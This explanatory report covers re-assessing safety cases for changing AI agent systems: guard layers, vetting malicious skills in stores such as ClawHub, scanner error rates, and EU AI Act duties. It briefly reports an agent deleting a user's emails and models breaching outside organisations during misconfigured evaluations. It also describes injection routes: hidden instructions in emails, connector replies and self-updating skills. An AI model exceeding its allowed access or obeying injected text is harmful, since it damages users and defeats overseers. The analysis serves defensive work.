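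If the Approval test succeeds, the module's public claim stays the same. An argument that uses only this claim to rule out unauthorised payments doesn't have to change, even though the evidence for the claim is new. If the result for Refusals is worse than before, any argument that relies on the old refusal rate has to be reopened. The shop can keep its claim about payments from being affected by basing it on Approval alone, which doesn't depend on what the model decides.

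The shop has to reopen four of the six modules, so it saves little here. It would save more if it replaced the filter, because it would have to review only the Filter module and the claim about leaked data.

Software could trace which checks a change affects. Zhao's design stores the results of earlier checks and, when a component changes, repeats only those that depend on it. The only demonstration is a worked example with illustrative numbers, in which a chatbot's operators add 2,000 documents that are 80 percent accurate to 8,000 that are 95 percent accurate. The software calculates a new accuracy of 92 percent. This is correct for a document chosen at random, but if half of the users' questions concerned the new documents, the average accuracy would be 87.5 percent. The software can identify which claim needs a new value, but somebody still has to check that the formula fits the way people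 use the system.

### Interactions that no module describes

The Refusals module reopened because it relies on Actions. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused fewer harmful tasks when they could merely see the available tools, so even a parcel-tracking tool could affect how the assistant handles refund requests. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that prompts, retrieved documents and tool interfaces shape a model's behavior so strongly that nobody can assess its safety separately from the system around it. The module about the model therefore relies on nearly everything in the prompt, so nearly every change reopens it, and it may also be the most expensive module to test.

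Aircraft engineers avoid such broad dependencies through partitioning, but a language model's context has no equivalent. The shop's instructions, the customer's message and the tool descriptions reach the model as one sequence of text. The scaffold can label each part, and training can make the model more likely to respect the labels. But nothing enforces the labels the way an aircraft platform enforces a memory boundary, so text from a stranger can still change how the model follows the shop's instructions. The integrator can measure how often this happens but can't rule it out.

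Some interactions happen outside the model's context. Before the change, the shop's employees typed in each refund. Now they confirm an order that the assistant has already filled in, and they may read it less carefully. If so, the claim that an employee approves every refund would still be true, and the Approval test would still pass, but the approval would prevent fewer mistakes. None of the six modules describes this effect.

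Aviation still has this kind of problem too. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to requirements that didn't cover every hazard. Their example is the fatal crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 whose requirements didn't address the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. Modules can satisfy all their contracts and still form an unsafe system if the contracts specify the wrong things.

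### Three layers of checks outside the model

If engineers can't guarantee what a model will do, they can rely on another component for the guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that in any critical system, a component with weak assurance needs another to compensate for it. This could be a guard that checks the weaker component's behavior while it runs, backed by strong evidence that the guard works. They criticize company safety frameworks for mostly adjusting the AI model instead. The data-flow rules that Doshi and colleagues propose would be one such guard.

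In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose three guards in sequence. Their example is a care-home robot directed by a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if they need it, without disturbing them during rest periods.

| Layer | What it checks | In the care home |
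|---|---|---|
| User | The plan follows the request, the rules and the user's permissions | Rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest periods |
| Operational | The current conditions are ones for which engineers have approved the robot | Blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Each movement stays within safe limits | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor |

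Each layer guarantees what the next layer assumes. If the layers fail with probabilities of at most 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.06. If a developer replaces the language model, the contracts can stay the same, but the integrator has to measure the probabilities again.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that the layers have to be separate because the information they need arrives at different times. Nobody can check the state of Room 15 before the robot has observed it, or a movement before it begins. This is a good reason to check at several stages, but their claim that three layers are "structurally required" is weaker than it sounds, because they accept that one component could contain all three stages and count this as another form of the same architecture. The third layer also fits a robot better than it fits the shop's assistant, for which the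 closest equivalent might be a refund limit in the payment software.

Bensalem and colleagues have proposed this architecture but have not built or tested it. They also can't yet say how to estimate the probabilities reliably, because standard statistical methods assume independent trials and each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones. If the same language model runs several layers, one misleading prompt could make them all fail. The bound of 0.06 would still hold if each probability were correct, but one layer might not catch another's mistake.

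Other researchers have tested guards that cover part of this design. Bensalem and colleagues report that AgentSpec, which enforces written rules while an agent runs, prevented unsafe actions in over 90 percent of tests with coding agents. Another tool, Agent-C, achieved perfect compliance with rules about the order of actions in retail and airline tasks. These results support enforcing rules outside the model, but they don't show that the rules were complete or that the three layers would work together.

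### Reusable arguments for changing AI systems

An integrator who often has to revise a safety case could also save time by reusing the form of the argument. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and in January 2026 published templates that organise claims, arguments and evidence, along with four patterns for problems that recur in AI systems.

The most relevant pattern covers systems that keep changing, including through new tools and scaffolds. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a named update. Three arguments support this claim: the team followed a formal procedure for changes, the new version did not perform significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and measurements during use stay within limits set beforehand. The case also includes records of who approved the update.

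A small test may fail to detect a real difference between versions. Small losses can also add up over several updates, so the shop should compare every new version with the one it originally approved and decide in advance how large a loss it will accept.

Lee and colleagues describe this pattern but don't test it. Their case study uses a different one, for tasks without a known correct answer. A government process for evaluating tenders normally has two human reviewers, and the study replaced one with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8 percent with the AI and 3.0 percent with two people. This is some evidence that the AI's scores match a person's about as closely as another person's would, though both reviewers could agree on a wrong score. The case study provides no evidence about re-assessing a system after a change.

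A direct test would start with a modular safety case for a working AI agent and a series of real changes to its tools, memory and permissions. One team would use the contracts to decide which modules to re-examine, while another would repeat the entire assessment. Comparing their results would show which problems the first team missed by relying on the contracts and how many working hours it saved. Neither the 2007 trial nor any of these AI proposals includes such a comparison.

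## Vetting skills, connectors and custom agents in public stores

Aircraft integrators know their suppliers and can ask them for evidence, but the shop can download a skill from a public store, where the supplier may be anyone with an account. Some stores check what they list. How much a buyer can rely on a store's approval in a safety argument depends on what the store checked, how reliable the check was and whether the product has changed since.

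### How ClawHub checks a skill

ClawHub is the store for OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. An installed skill has the agent's access to tools and data. When OpenClaw announced its first scans, it warned that a malicious skill could steal sensitive information, run commands, send messages on the user's behalf and download other programs.

At the start of 2026, almost anyone could publish a skill in a public store. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a publisher needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old, and no store linked skills to a verified identity. By 5 February, security researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

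OpenClaw responded by adding scans from VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, according to *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 9 February 2026). The scans included a language model's analysis of the whole skill. ClawHub automatically approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. But publishers could list a skill before its first scan had finished.

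According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub now keeps a new release out of search and download until automated checks of those exact files have finished. It doesn't publish the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out. The publisher must also have the right to publish under the chosen name. This protects a company's name from impostors, but it doesn't establish who is behind an unknown name.

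OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists four sources for a skill's audit result: NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G, VirusTotal, and ClawHub's own ClawScan, which reviews the other findings together. ClawScan mainly compares the powers a skill requests with its stated purpose. Users see an audit status, such as "Pass" or "Review", and a separate risk level for how much power the skill would have in normal use. An honest skill that posts to the user's social media account could therefore have a medium risk level. OpenClaw calls the audits strong signals but not a guarantee.

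People get involved mainly when something goes wrong. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report a listing, and ClawHub can hide it, revoke it or ban its publisher, who can appeal. Grounds for a report include malicious content, impersonation and undeclared permissions. But a user who finds a vulnerability in a skill's own code has to report it to the skill's publisher, because ClawHub doesn't maintain other people's code. A skill that isn't malicious but has a dangerous flaw may therefore stay in the store.

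Checking every skill by hand would take a large staff. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June, or by about 349 a day. If each review took 20 minutes, the new listings alone would require about 116 hours a day, enough work for 15 people with no days off. User feedback doesn't make up for missing reviews, since 78 percent of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment. A text search of the readable skills found signs of privileged abilities in 85 percent of them, most often running commands or using the network.

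### Malicious skills and merely risky ones

*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set out to find how many skills are malicious in two other stores, skills.rest and SkillsMP. The team collected 98,380 skills in January 2026, searched their code and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading passwords or sending data to an outside address, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed the 762 independently and called a skill malicious only if both agreed.

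They confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16 percent of the sample. One publisher had made 85 of them, each imitating a different brand. The researchers consider 157 a lower bound, partly because most of the unconfirmed candidates they rechecked contained code that hadn't become active during the test. After they reported all 157, the stores removed 147 within 30 days.

Some of the 157 skills may not be malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and judged 95 to be malicious, 34 to be benign, and 28 to be either risky without bad intent or too unclear to classify. Liu and colleagues cite the removals as independent confirmation, but a store may remove a skill as a precaution without deciding what its author intended.

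The distinction matters even more in a scan by Snyk, which sells security tools, including a scanner for skills. For *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another store, skills.sh. They manually confirmed 76 as malicious, at least eight of which were still available on ClawHub at publication. Their scanner found a critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4 percent. Even if all 76 are among those 534, about six in seven of the skills with a critical problem were not confirmed as malicious.

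Snyk has a commercial reason to make the problem look large, so the manually confirmed cases are better evidence than the scanner's total. Many of Snyk's less severe findings are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, not attacks. For example, 17.7 percent of ClawHub skills read content from third parties, which gives strangers a chance to inject instructions. A skill that summarises product reviews has to read such content. The shop might reasonably install it in an assistant that has no private data, but a skill that steals passwords would be unacceptable in any set-up.

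The share of confirmed malicious skills was about 1.9 percent in Snyk's scan and 0.16 percent in Liu's. The two groups examined different stores and used different methods, and a few prolific attackers can change the count within days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 harmful skills that researchers found between 27 January and 1 February. None of these figures is a stable estimate of the risk from a skill the shop might install today.

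### Checks in other stores

The same agents can get skills from stores with very different rules. Yang and colleagues found that skills.sh uses scanning services from three companies, including Snyk, and that SkillMD combines its own rules with scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. They found no scanner at SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, or at skills.rest. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), SkillHub rates skills on six qualities, including security, practicality and innovation, so a buyer who sees a high overall score still has to check the security rating.

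Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, which suggests that curation may help. But it compared them with the whole of ClawHub, so the difference may come from the skills' popularity rather than the store's checks. Popularity is also easy to fake, and the attackers on ClawHub inflated their download counts and ratings. OpenClaw's current rules for ClawHub forbid publishers from manipulating such signals.

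Custom agents can break a store's rules without containing any malware. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which Shen and others examined 755,297 custom GPTs in OpenAI's GPT Store and identified 2,051 that violated policy, for example by leaking private information or producing harmful content. That is about one in 370, not counting any violations the researchers didn't detect.

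A custom GPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so it lacks a skill's direct access to the user's computer. Enforcement is also easier, because OpenAI can switch off a GPT for everyone at once. When ClawHub hides a skill, nobody new can install it, but copies already downloaded stay on users' computers until someone deletes them.

### How often an alarm is right

Malicious skills are rare, so even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that a store has 10,000 skills, of which 50 are malicious. Its scanner catches 90 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

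true alarms = 50 × 0.90 = 45

false alarms = 9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498

share of alarms that are right = 45 ÷ (45 + 498) ≈ 8%

If the store blocked every flagged skill, it would reject about eleven honest publishers for each malicious one it stopped. If it only displayed a warning, users would soon learn that most warnings are false alarms.

The scanner is still useful for deciding what people should review. At 20 minutes per skill, checking all 10,000 by hand would take about 3,300 hours. Checking the 543 flagged skills would take about 180 hours and could stop 45 of the 50 malicious ones. The other five would remain among some 9,460 approved skills, so about 1 in 1,900 approved skills would be malicious, compared with 1 in 200 before the scan.

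Yang and colleagues tested six real scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Other researchers had written most of the malicious skills as test examples. Several scanners rely on a language model, and the choice of model affected the results. The table applies some of the measured rates to the same hypothetical store.

| Scanner and language model | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
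|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical scanner | 90% | 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 47 | 627 | 7% |
| A.I.G, GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 43 | 846 | 5% |
| SkillSpector, GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 47 | 2,209 | 2% |
| ClawHub's fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% | 4 | 0 | 100% |

In the test, almost 96 percent of skill-vetter's alarms were right, because 60 percent of the skills were malicious. In the hypothetical store, only 7 percent of its alarms would be right. Buyers need the second figure, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise the first.

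Besides its fixed rules, ClawHub uses ClawScan, which assesses findings from several scanners together, so the store's overall error rates could be better or worse than any row in the table. Some of its scanners raise alarms very often. When Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's published reports on about 85,000 skills, SkillSpector had recommended against installing 45.8 percent of them.

Many false alarms came from ordinary behavior. More than a third of the mistaken findings that Yang and colleagues examined concerned access to passwords, keys or local data. In one case, a scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent its access key to the company that issued it, which is how such services normally identify their customers. The researchers then rewrote skill-vetter's instructions so that it checked whether a sensitive action served the skill's purpose. On one new set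 of 150 benign skills, false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from an average of 66 to 9, and the scanner also missed fewer malicious skills. Overall accuracy improved in eight of nine comparisons.

### Scanners that disagree

A scanner can score higher in its maker's tests than in independent ones. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that A.I.G achieved an F1 score above 0.98 on Tencent's own benchmark with the strongest language models. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. In tests by Yang and colleagues, A.I.G scored between 0.86 and 0.90 overall, and about 0.87 on a sample from Tencent's benchmark. Those tests used different language models and may have counted borderline results differently, so Tencent's figure isn't necessarily wrong. But a buyer would need to know which model the store uses before relying on that figure.

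The scanners' verdicts can also change from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran the scanners three times with the same model on 129 real skills that Liu's team had originally labelled malicious. A.I.G changed its verdict at least once on 64 percent of them and SkillSpector on 57 percent. These were difficult cases, and the verdicts were steadier on most other sets. Still, a single "Pass" from one of these scanners is weak evidence that a borderline skill is safe.

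Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. They selected 180 skills for which they could verify every file, and two people with security experience labelled them without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers marked 69 as needing a closer look, a broader category than malicious. The language-model scanner flagged 61 percent of such skills, VirusTotal 25 percent and the fixed rules 22 percent. Among the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would still have looked more closely at 24 percent.

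In the tests by Yang and colleagues, scanners that used a language model caught between 69 and 95 percent of malicious skills, the only kind they had to find. VirusTotal looks for malware, so it shouldn't be expected to catch every careless use of a password. The eligible skills also came from a pool of only 276, so the rates may not hold for the whole store. ClawHub has since added more checks and begun to hold back releases until the checks finish.

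Using several scanners doesn't remove the problem, because they often disagree about which skills to flag. Xiong and Zhang compared the results for 61,990 skills that three scanners had all covered. At least one scanner flagged 39 percent of them, but all three flagged only 446. Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would empty much of the store, and blocking only those that all three flag would let most flagged skills through. Koc and Paz (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, found similarly little agreement among a later set of scanners. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation and Paz for NVIDIA, so they had little reason to exaggerate the disagreement. *Context Matters* (2026) also reports low agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh.

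Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills on ClawHub that had not been blocked. OpenClaw deleted them after the team reported them. Scanning reduces the number of malicious skills a buyer will encounter, but it doesn't justify ruling them out in a safety argument.

### Why approval expires

A store can inspect all the files of a self-contained skill, but a remote connector runs on its supplier's server. Suppose the shop installs a parcel-tracking connector that returned only delivery dates when the store tested it. Six months later, the supplier changes the server so that each reply also includes an instruction for the assistant to offer the customer a refund. The store's listing, the connector's address and the shop's software are unchanged. Re-scanning the listing would miss the change, because the new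 text exists only on the server.

A skill can have the same weakness if it loads instructions from elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for the website Moltbook that downloaded a new copy of its own instructions every few hours. The site's operator could therefore change what every user's agent did without any new review. Outside code or instructions of this kind appeared in 2.9 percent of ClawHub skills and in 21 percent of the confirmed malicious ones.

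The supplier can change too. ClawHub lets publishers transfer skills and packages to a new owner. A buyer who trusted the original publisher then depends on the new owner, even if the transfer leaves the files unchanged.

Several measures make approval last longer or limit the damage when it fails:

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Keeps the installed files as they are | The skill may load new content; security fixes don't arrive |
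| Signed description | Reveals any change to the description after signing | The server may behave differently behind the same description |
| Review on change | Checks each new release | The supplier may change a server without declaring it |
| Narrow permissions | Limits what a connector can reach | The connector can misuse the access it has |
| Revocation | Ends access once someone finds a problem | Harm may already have occurred |

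ClawHub lets users pin skills. According to OpenClaw, the command to update all skills skips pinned ones, and users have to unpin a skill before updating it. By default, the software also doesn't overwrite a skill whose local files don't match a known version. Pinning alone would achieve little for the Moltbook skill, because that skill replaced its own instructions.

The reviewer signs the exact text of a tool's description with a secret key, and the agent's software checks the signature before showing that text to the model. If the supplier changes one word, the check fails. This is useful because the model reads the description even when it doesn't call the tool. But the signature doesn't cover the tool's later replies, so the refund message from the parcel tracker would still get through.

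Stores could realistically afford to scan skills repeatedly. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a scan with a language model cost between 0.04 cents and 55 cents, so scanning 10,000 skills would cost at most about $5,500. People would still have to examine the alarms. To recheck a remote connector, a store would have to send test requests to the live server and compare the replies with earlier ones. This would show only how the server answered those requests at that moment.

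Narrow permissions are the safeguard that depends least on someone noticing a change. If the parcel tracker can receive only a parcel number, it can't obtain the customer's address, whatever its supplier does to the server. If the assistant has no means of paying a refund, a message telling it to pay one can cause confusion but not a payment. The shop also needs to be able to cancel the connector's access key itself, because the store could take days to remove the listing.

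### What approval doesn't cover in the shop's own system

Suppose the shop finds a skill for handling returns that has a "Pass" from ClawHub. The pass shows only that automated checks of a particular version, on a particular date, found no reason to block it. The shop should record the version and date, because the pass doesn't cover later releases.

The store has no information about what the skill will be able to reach. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same text can give an agent different powers depending on the system's tools and permissions. On the shop's original website assistant, an instruction to send the customer a confirmation can only produce text in the chat window. Once the shop adds the email connector, the same instruction can lead the assistant to send an email that bypasses the output filter. The skill's files and rating would be the same in both cases.

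ClawHub also audits each release separately, so its rating doesn't cover combinations with the shop's other skills, which can be harmful even when each skill's developer meant well. The rating also doesn't replace the shop's own refusal tests and data-flow checks.

The shop could run these in a copy of its system with invented customers and no connection to real payments. It should test some ordinary returns, some unjustified ones and a stranger's message that contains instructions. If the assistant files a refund order it shouldn't, the skill isn't ready for the shop, even if its files are sound and the store was right to approve it.

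## Who has to re-assess an integration under EU rules and provider terms

The shop can test a new skill or connector in a copy of its own system, but some of its assumptions depend on things it can't inspect, such as the model's training and the changes a connector's supplier makes on a remote server. Laws and contracts partly determine which organisation has to check these things, and that organisation isn't always able to do so.

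### Five parties to one integration

Suppose the shop hired a software agency to build its assistant. The agency is then the integrator and the shop is the deployer. The agency uses a commercial model and an email connector from a public store.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, weights, results of its own tests | The model and its built-in safeguards | The model, including versions that don't refuse |
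| Agency (integrator) | Prompts, tool calls, stored memories | The scaffold, the tools and the choice of model | The assembled assistant, with invented customers |
| Connector's publisher | Its own code and the requests that reach its server | The connector, sometimes without telling anyone | The connector alone |
| Store | The files or description that the publisher submitted | The listing | Those files, but not a server's later replies |
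| Shop (deployer) | Customers, employees and actual refunds | Permissions and approval steps | How well its employees catch bad refunds |

None of the parties in the table can see the whole system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a similar customer-service chatbot and notes that each party usually sees and controls only the components it manages. Publishing the model's weights would only partly help, because the software around the model could still be secret.

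The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider of a general-purpose AI model" and the agency the "provider of an AI system". *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that these can be different companies, each with its own duties.

### Which EU rules apply now

The AI Act's duties start at different times. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, those for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Transparency rules also took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that these rules apply to any product that talks to users. The shop's customers therefore have to know they are dealing with an AI system.

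The stricter rules for high-risk systems were due on the same day. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries and recommends refunds probably isn't on the list, so the high-risk rules probably won't apply to it as long as its purpose stays the same. They would apply if the shop had it rank job applicants.

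### What a developer has to tell integrators

Developers of general-purpose models have to write two sets of documents and keep them up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The first set, which regulators can request, describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes the test results. The second set must give integrators a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own legal duties, but the developer may protect its trade secrets. Openly licensed models with public weights are exempt from both requirements unless they pose a systemic risk, meaning roughly that they could cause harm on a very large scale.

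The agency may therefore learn that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in emails, but not how often it did so in the developer's tests. The phrase "foreseeable unintended outcomes" doesn't appear in Article 53, although Teichmann (2026) writes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the article also requires developers to document them. The article doesn't require a developer to test its model with anyone's refund tool either.

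Developers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with these duties. In the code's transparency chapter, signatories commit to keeping the documents for integrators up to date. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories have 14 days to provide any further information an integrator requests, except in exceptional circumstances. An integrator who thinks a developer has broken the rules can complain through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

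### When a new integration reopens the developer's report

The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories write a Model Report that explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, more computing power while the model runs, and material changes in how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems.

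Much like change-impact analysis, this rule depends on whether the old argument still holds, not on whether the developer has released a new model. A refund tool for one shop would hardly undermine an argument about large-scale harm, but a standard connector that gave the model access to millions of mailboxes might.

The deadline depends on the kind of change. A developer that deliberately changes a model has to complete a full risk assessment and update its report before putting the changed version on the market. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The Code doesn't make clear which deadline applies when a developer adds a browser to its product without changing the model's weights. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent before releasing it, but a developer could argue that the Code allows it to wait until after release. For their most capable models, signatories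 also send the regulator an updated report every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting are unchanged or another exception applies.

Evaluations should match the model's expected use, for example through suitable scaffolds and tools, according to the summary of the relevant appendix in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). But a developer can only test the uses it expects. The Code reflects this limit, since signatories need to describe how their model fits into AI systems only as far as they are aware of it.

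The agency may also never see the updated report. The developer sends the full version to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Agreements with suppliers

The European Commission's *Article 25* page explains who is responsible for a high-risk system after a change. A company takes over the integrator's legal duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, or makes a "substantial modification", roughly one that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The original integrator must then help the new one. Since the Omnibus, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, known failure modes and, where relevant, access for testing.

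It can be hard to tell when a purpose has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant, which some of the HR staff use to compare job candidates. It is unclear whether the company has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. If the supplier later adds tools and planning, the assistant might start to influence recruitment without anyone deciding that it should. Article 25 applies to the party that changed the purpose, and here there may be none. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines do cover agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

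Integrators of high-risk systems also need a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or service they use. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply with the law. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend such duties to model developers, and the amended article now names AI models. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models.

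This requirement fits poorly with agents that find their tools during a task. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that an integrator cannot realistically sign an agreement with every web service an agent might call. A service's provider may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Many such services are free of charge but not open source, so the exemption doesn't cover them.

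Schnurr proposes that integrators make agreements only with their direct suppliers, who would collect information from their own suppliers. An integrator that buys an agent combining five models and ten data services would then need one agreement with the agent's supplier, without 15 more for the models and data services. The drawback is that news of a change has to pass through another company before it reaches the integrator.

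Schnurr also wants these duties to apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This would protect a search engine's operator from requests by companies it doesn't know, but the integrator would have no right to information from the suppliers of the components most likely to change unnoticed. The integrator could respond by limiting the agent to services it has a contract with. Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions, but the think tank that published it received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft. Those companies would benefit from a narrow duty.

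### Deployers who can't run the necessary test

If the shop did use the assistant to rank job applicants, it would have further duties from December 2027, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists. The shop would have to follow the instructions for use, give competent employees the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the shop had reason to think that the system posed a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to stop using it and inform the integrator and the authorities.

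The shop can do most of this itself, and only the shop can find out whether its staff read the rankings critically or just accept them. But it is less able to check a claim in the instructions that the assistant ignores commands hidden in CVs. If the shop sends in a dozen trick CVs and none of them works, it still knows little about what a skilled attacker could do. The developer can make thousands of attempts and compare the model with earlier versions. Article 25 gives a right to access for testing only to a company that takes over as the provider of the system, so the shop would have to accept all of a provider's duties to get it.

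A model developer may have to reconsider its Model Report when integrations change, but it sees at most the text that passes through its model. It can't tell whether a €400 order waits for an employee's approval or goes straight to the bank, because that text could stay the same if the shop switches to automatic approval.

### Provider terms and Singapore's framework

Contracts often assign responsibility to a party without giving it the means to check. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have made customers responsible for judging whether a model's output suits their purpose, including whether a person should review it. This is reasonable for a shop's refund recommendations, since the shop knows its own policy, but less reasonable for a rare failure that the shop couldn't find with any test it could afford.

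Terms can also remove a duty to help. Under Article 25, the original provider of an AI system doesn't have to assist a new one if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr wants suppliers of tools to be able to exclude high-risk uses similarly. To prevent abuse, the exclusion wouldn't count if a supplier had a contract for such a system and had advertised its tool for that purpose, or knew about the use and accepted it.

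Wibowo and Polyzos divide the work between developers and agent builders. They expect builders to write safeguards for their own application, vet outside data and add guardrails in case the model fails. This is sound advice for the agency, but it doesn't cover when it should repeat its tests.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, fits the shop's situation more closely. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data in advance, decide which actions need a person's approval, and test and monitor the agent throughout its life. The shop could apply all of this to its refund assistant, which the EU's high-risk rules probably won't cover. But the framework is voluntary, so it gives the shop no right to demand anything from a supplier.

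### Who checks that a test is isolated

Several incidents in 2026 showed that developers also depend on other companies. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Meta blamed an incident of its own on a testing partner's misconfiguration.

A test of hacking ability relies on the assumption that the model can't reach any real target. This assumption is about the test environment, so evidence about the model can't support it. Even if a misconfiguration may explain how a model got out of that environment, it still has to be determined who should have noticed the fault before the test began.

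Whoever sets up the network is best placed to check it, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run. If a partner sets it up, the partner should run the check. But the developer decides whether to supply a capable model, possibly with its refusals removed, and probably knows better than the partner what the model might try. The developer should therefore ask for the result of the check and withhold the model until it has the result. If each company assumes the other has checked, the test may start without any check.

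Under the Code, a signatory whose model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach normally has to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It also has to investigate the cause. The Code calls for signatories to assign responsibility for risk at every level of their own organisation, from the board to operational teams. It doesn't divide the work between a developer and its testing partner, so their contract needs to name the person who checks the isolation and the person who confirms the result.

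### The shop's four changes

The shop can divide responsibility for its own system in the same way. For each change, one party arranges the re-assessment and the others give it the information it can't get itself.

| Change | Who arranges the re-assessment | What to test | What others must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Agency | Refusals with the tool installed; whether every order waits for an employee | Developer: known failures in tool use. Payment supplier: notice before it changes how orders wait |
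| Email connector | Agency | Emails with hidden instructions; whether outgoing mail passes through the filter | Publisher: notice before it changes the server. Store: the version and date of its check |
| Memory | Agency | The same requests with different stored memories | Shop: samples of real memories and reports of strange answers |
| Automatic approval | Shop | Planted unjustified refunds, given to both the employee and the software | Agency: what information the software uses. Payment supplier: a refund limit that works |

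The agency does most of the testing, but the shop should decide whether the results are good enough, because it pays for bad refunds. The table also assumes that the agency installs the tools. If an employee of the shop can connect the mailbox by ticking a box, the shop controls that change and has to arrange the tests. The agency could lock the setting, or have the software alert the agency and keep the connector off until someone has run the tests.

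The high-risk rules probably don't apply, so the shop would have to put these duties in its contracts. It can probably do so with the agency, but a large model developer is unlikely to negotiate with one shop, and the connector's publisher may be an unknown person with an account. Where the shop can't get a promise to announce changes, it has to rely on narrow permissions.

### The case for control, and harms between components

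Teichmann argues that legal duties should depend on who controls a component, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can prevent it. On all four criteria, the duties for automatic approval would fall to the shop, which makes the decision, knows which refunds customers try to obtain unfairly, saves an employee's time and can plant test cases. With the email connector, different parties meet different criteria. The shop benefits, but the agency can better foresee that mail will bypass the filter, and the developer is best able to train the model to ignore hidden instructions.

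The most practical approach is for whoever controls a change to re-assess the integration, because they know about the change first and can postpone it until the tests are finished. Anyone else would first have to find out that something had changed.

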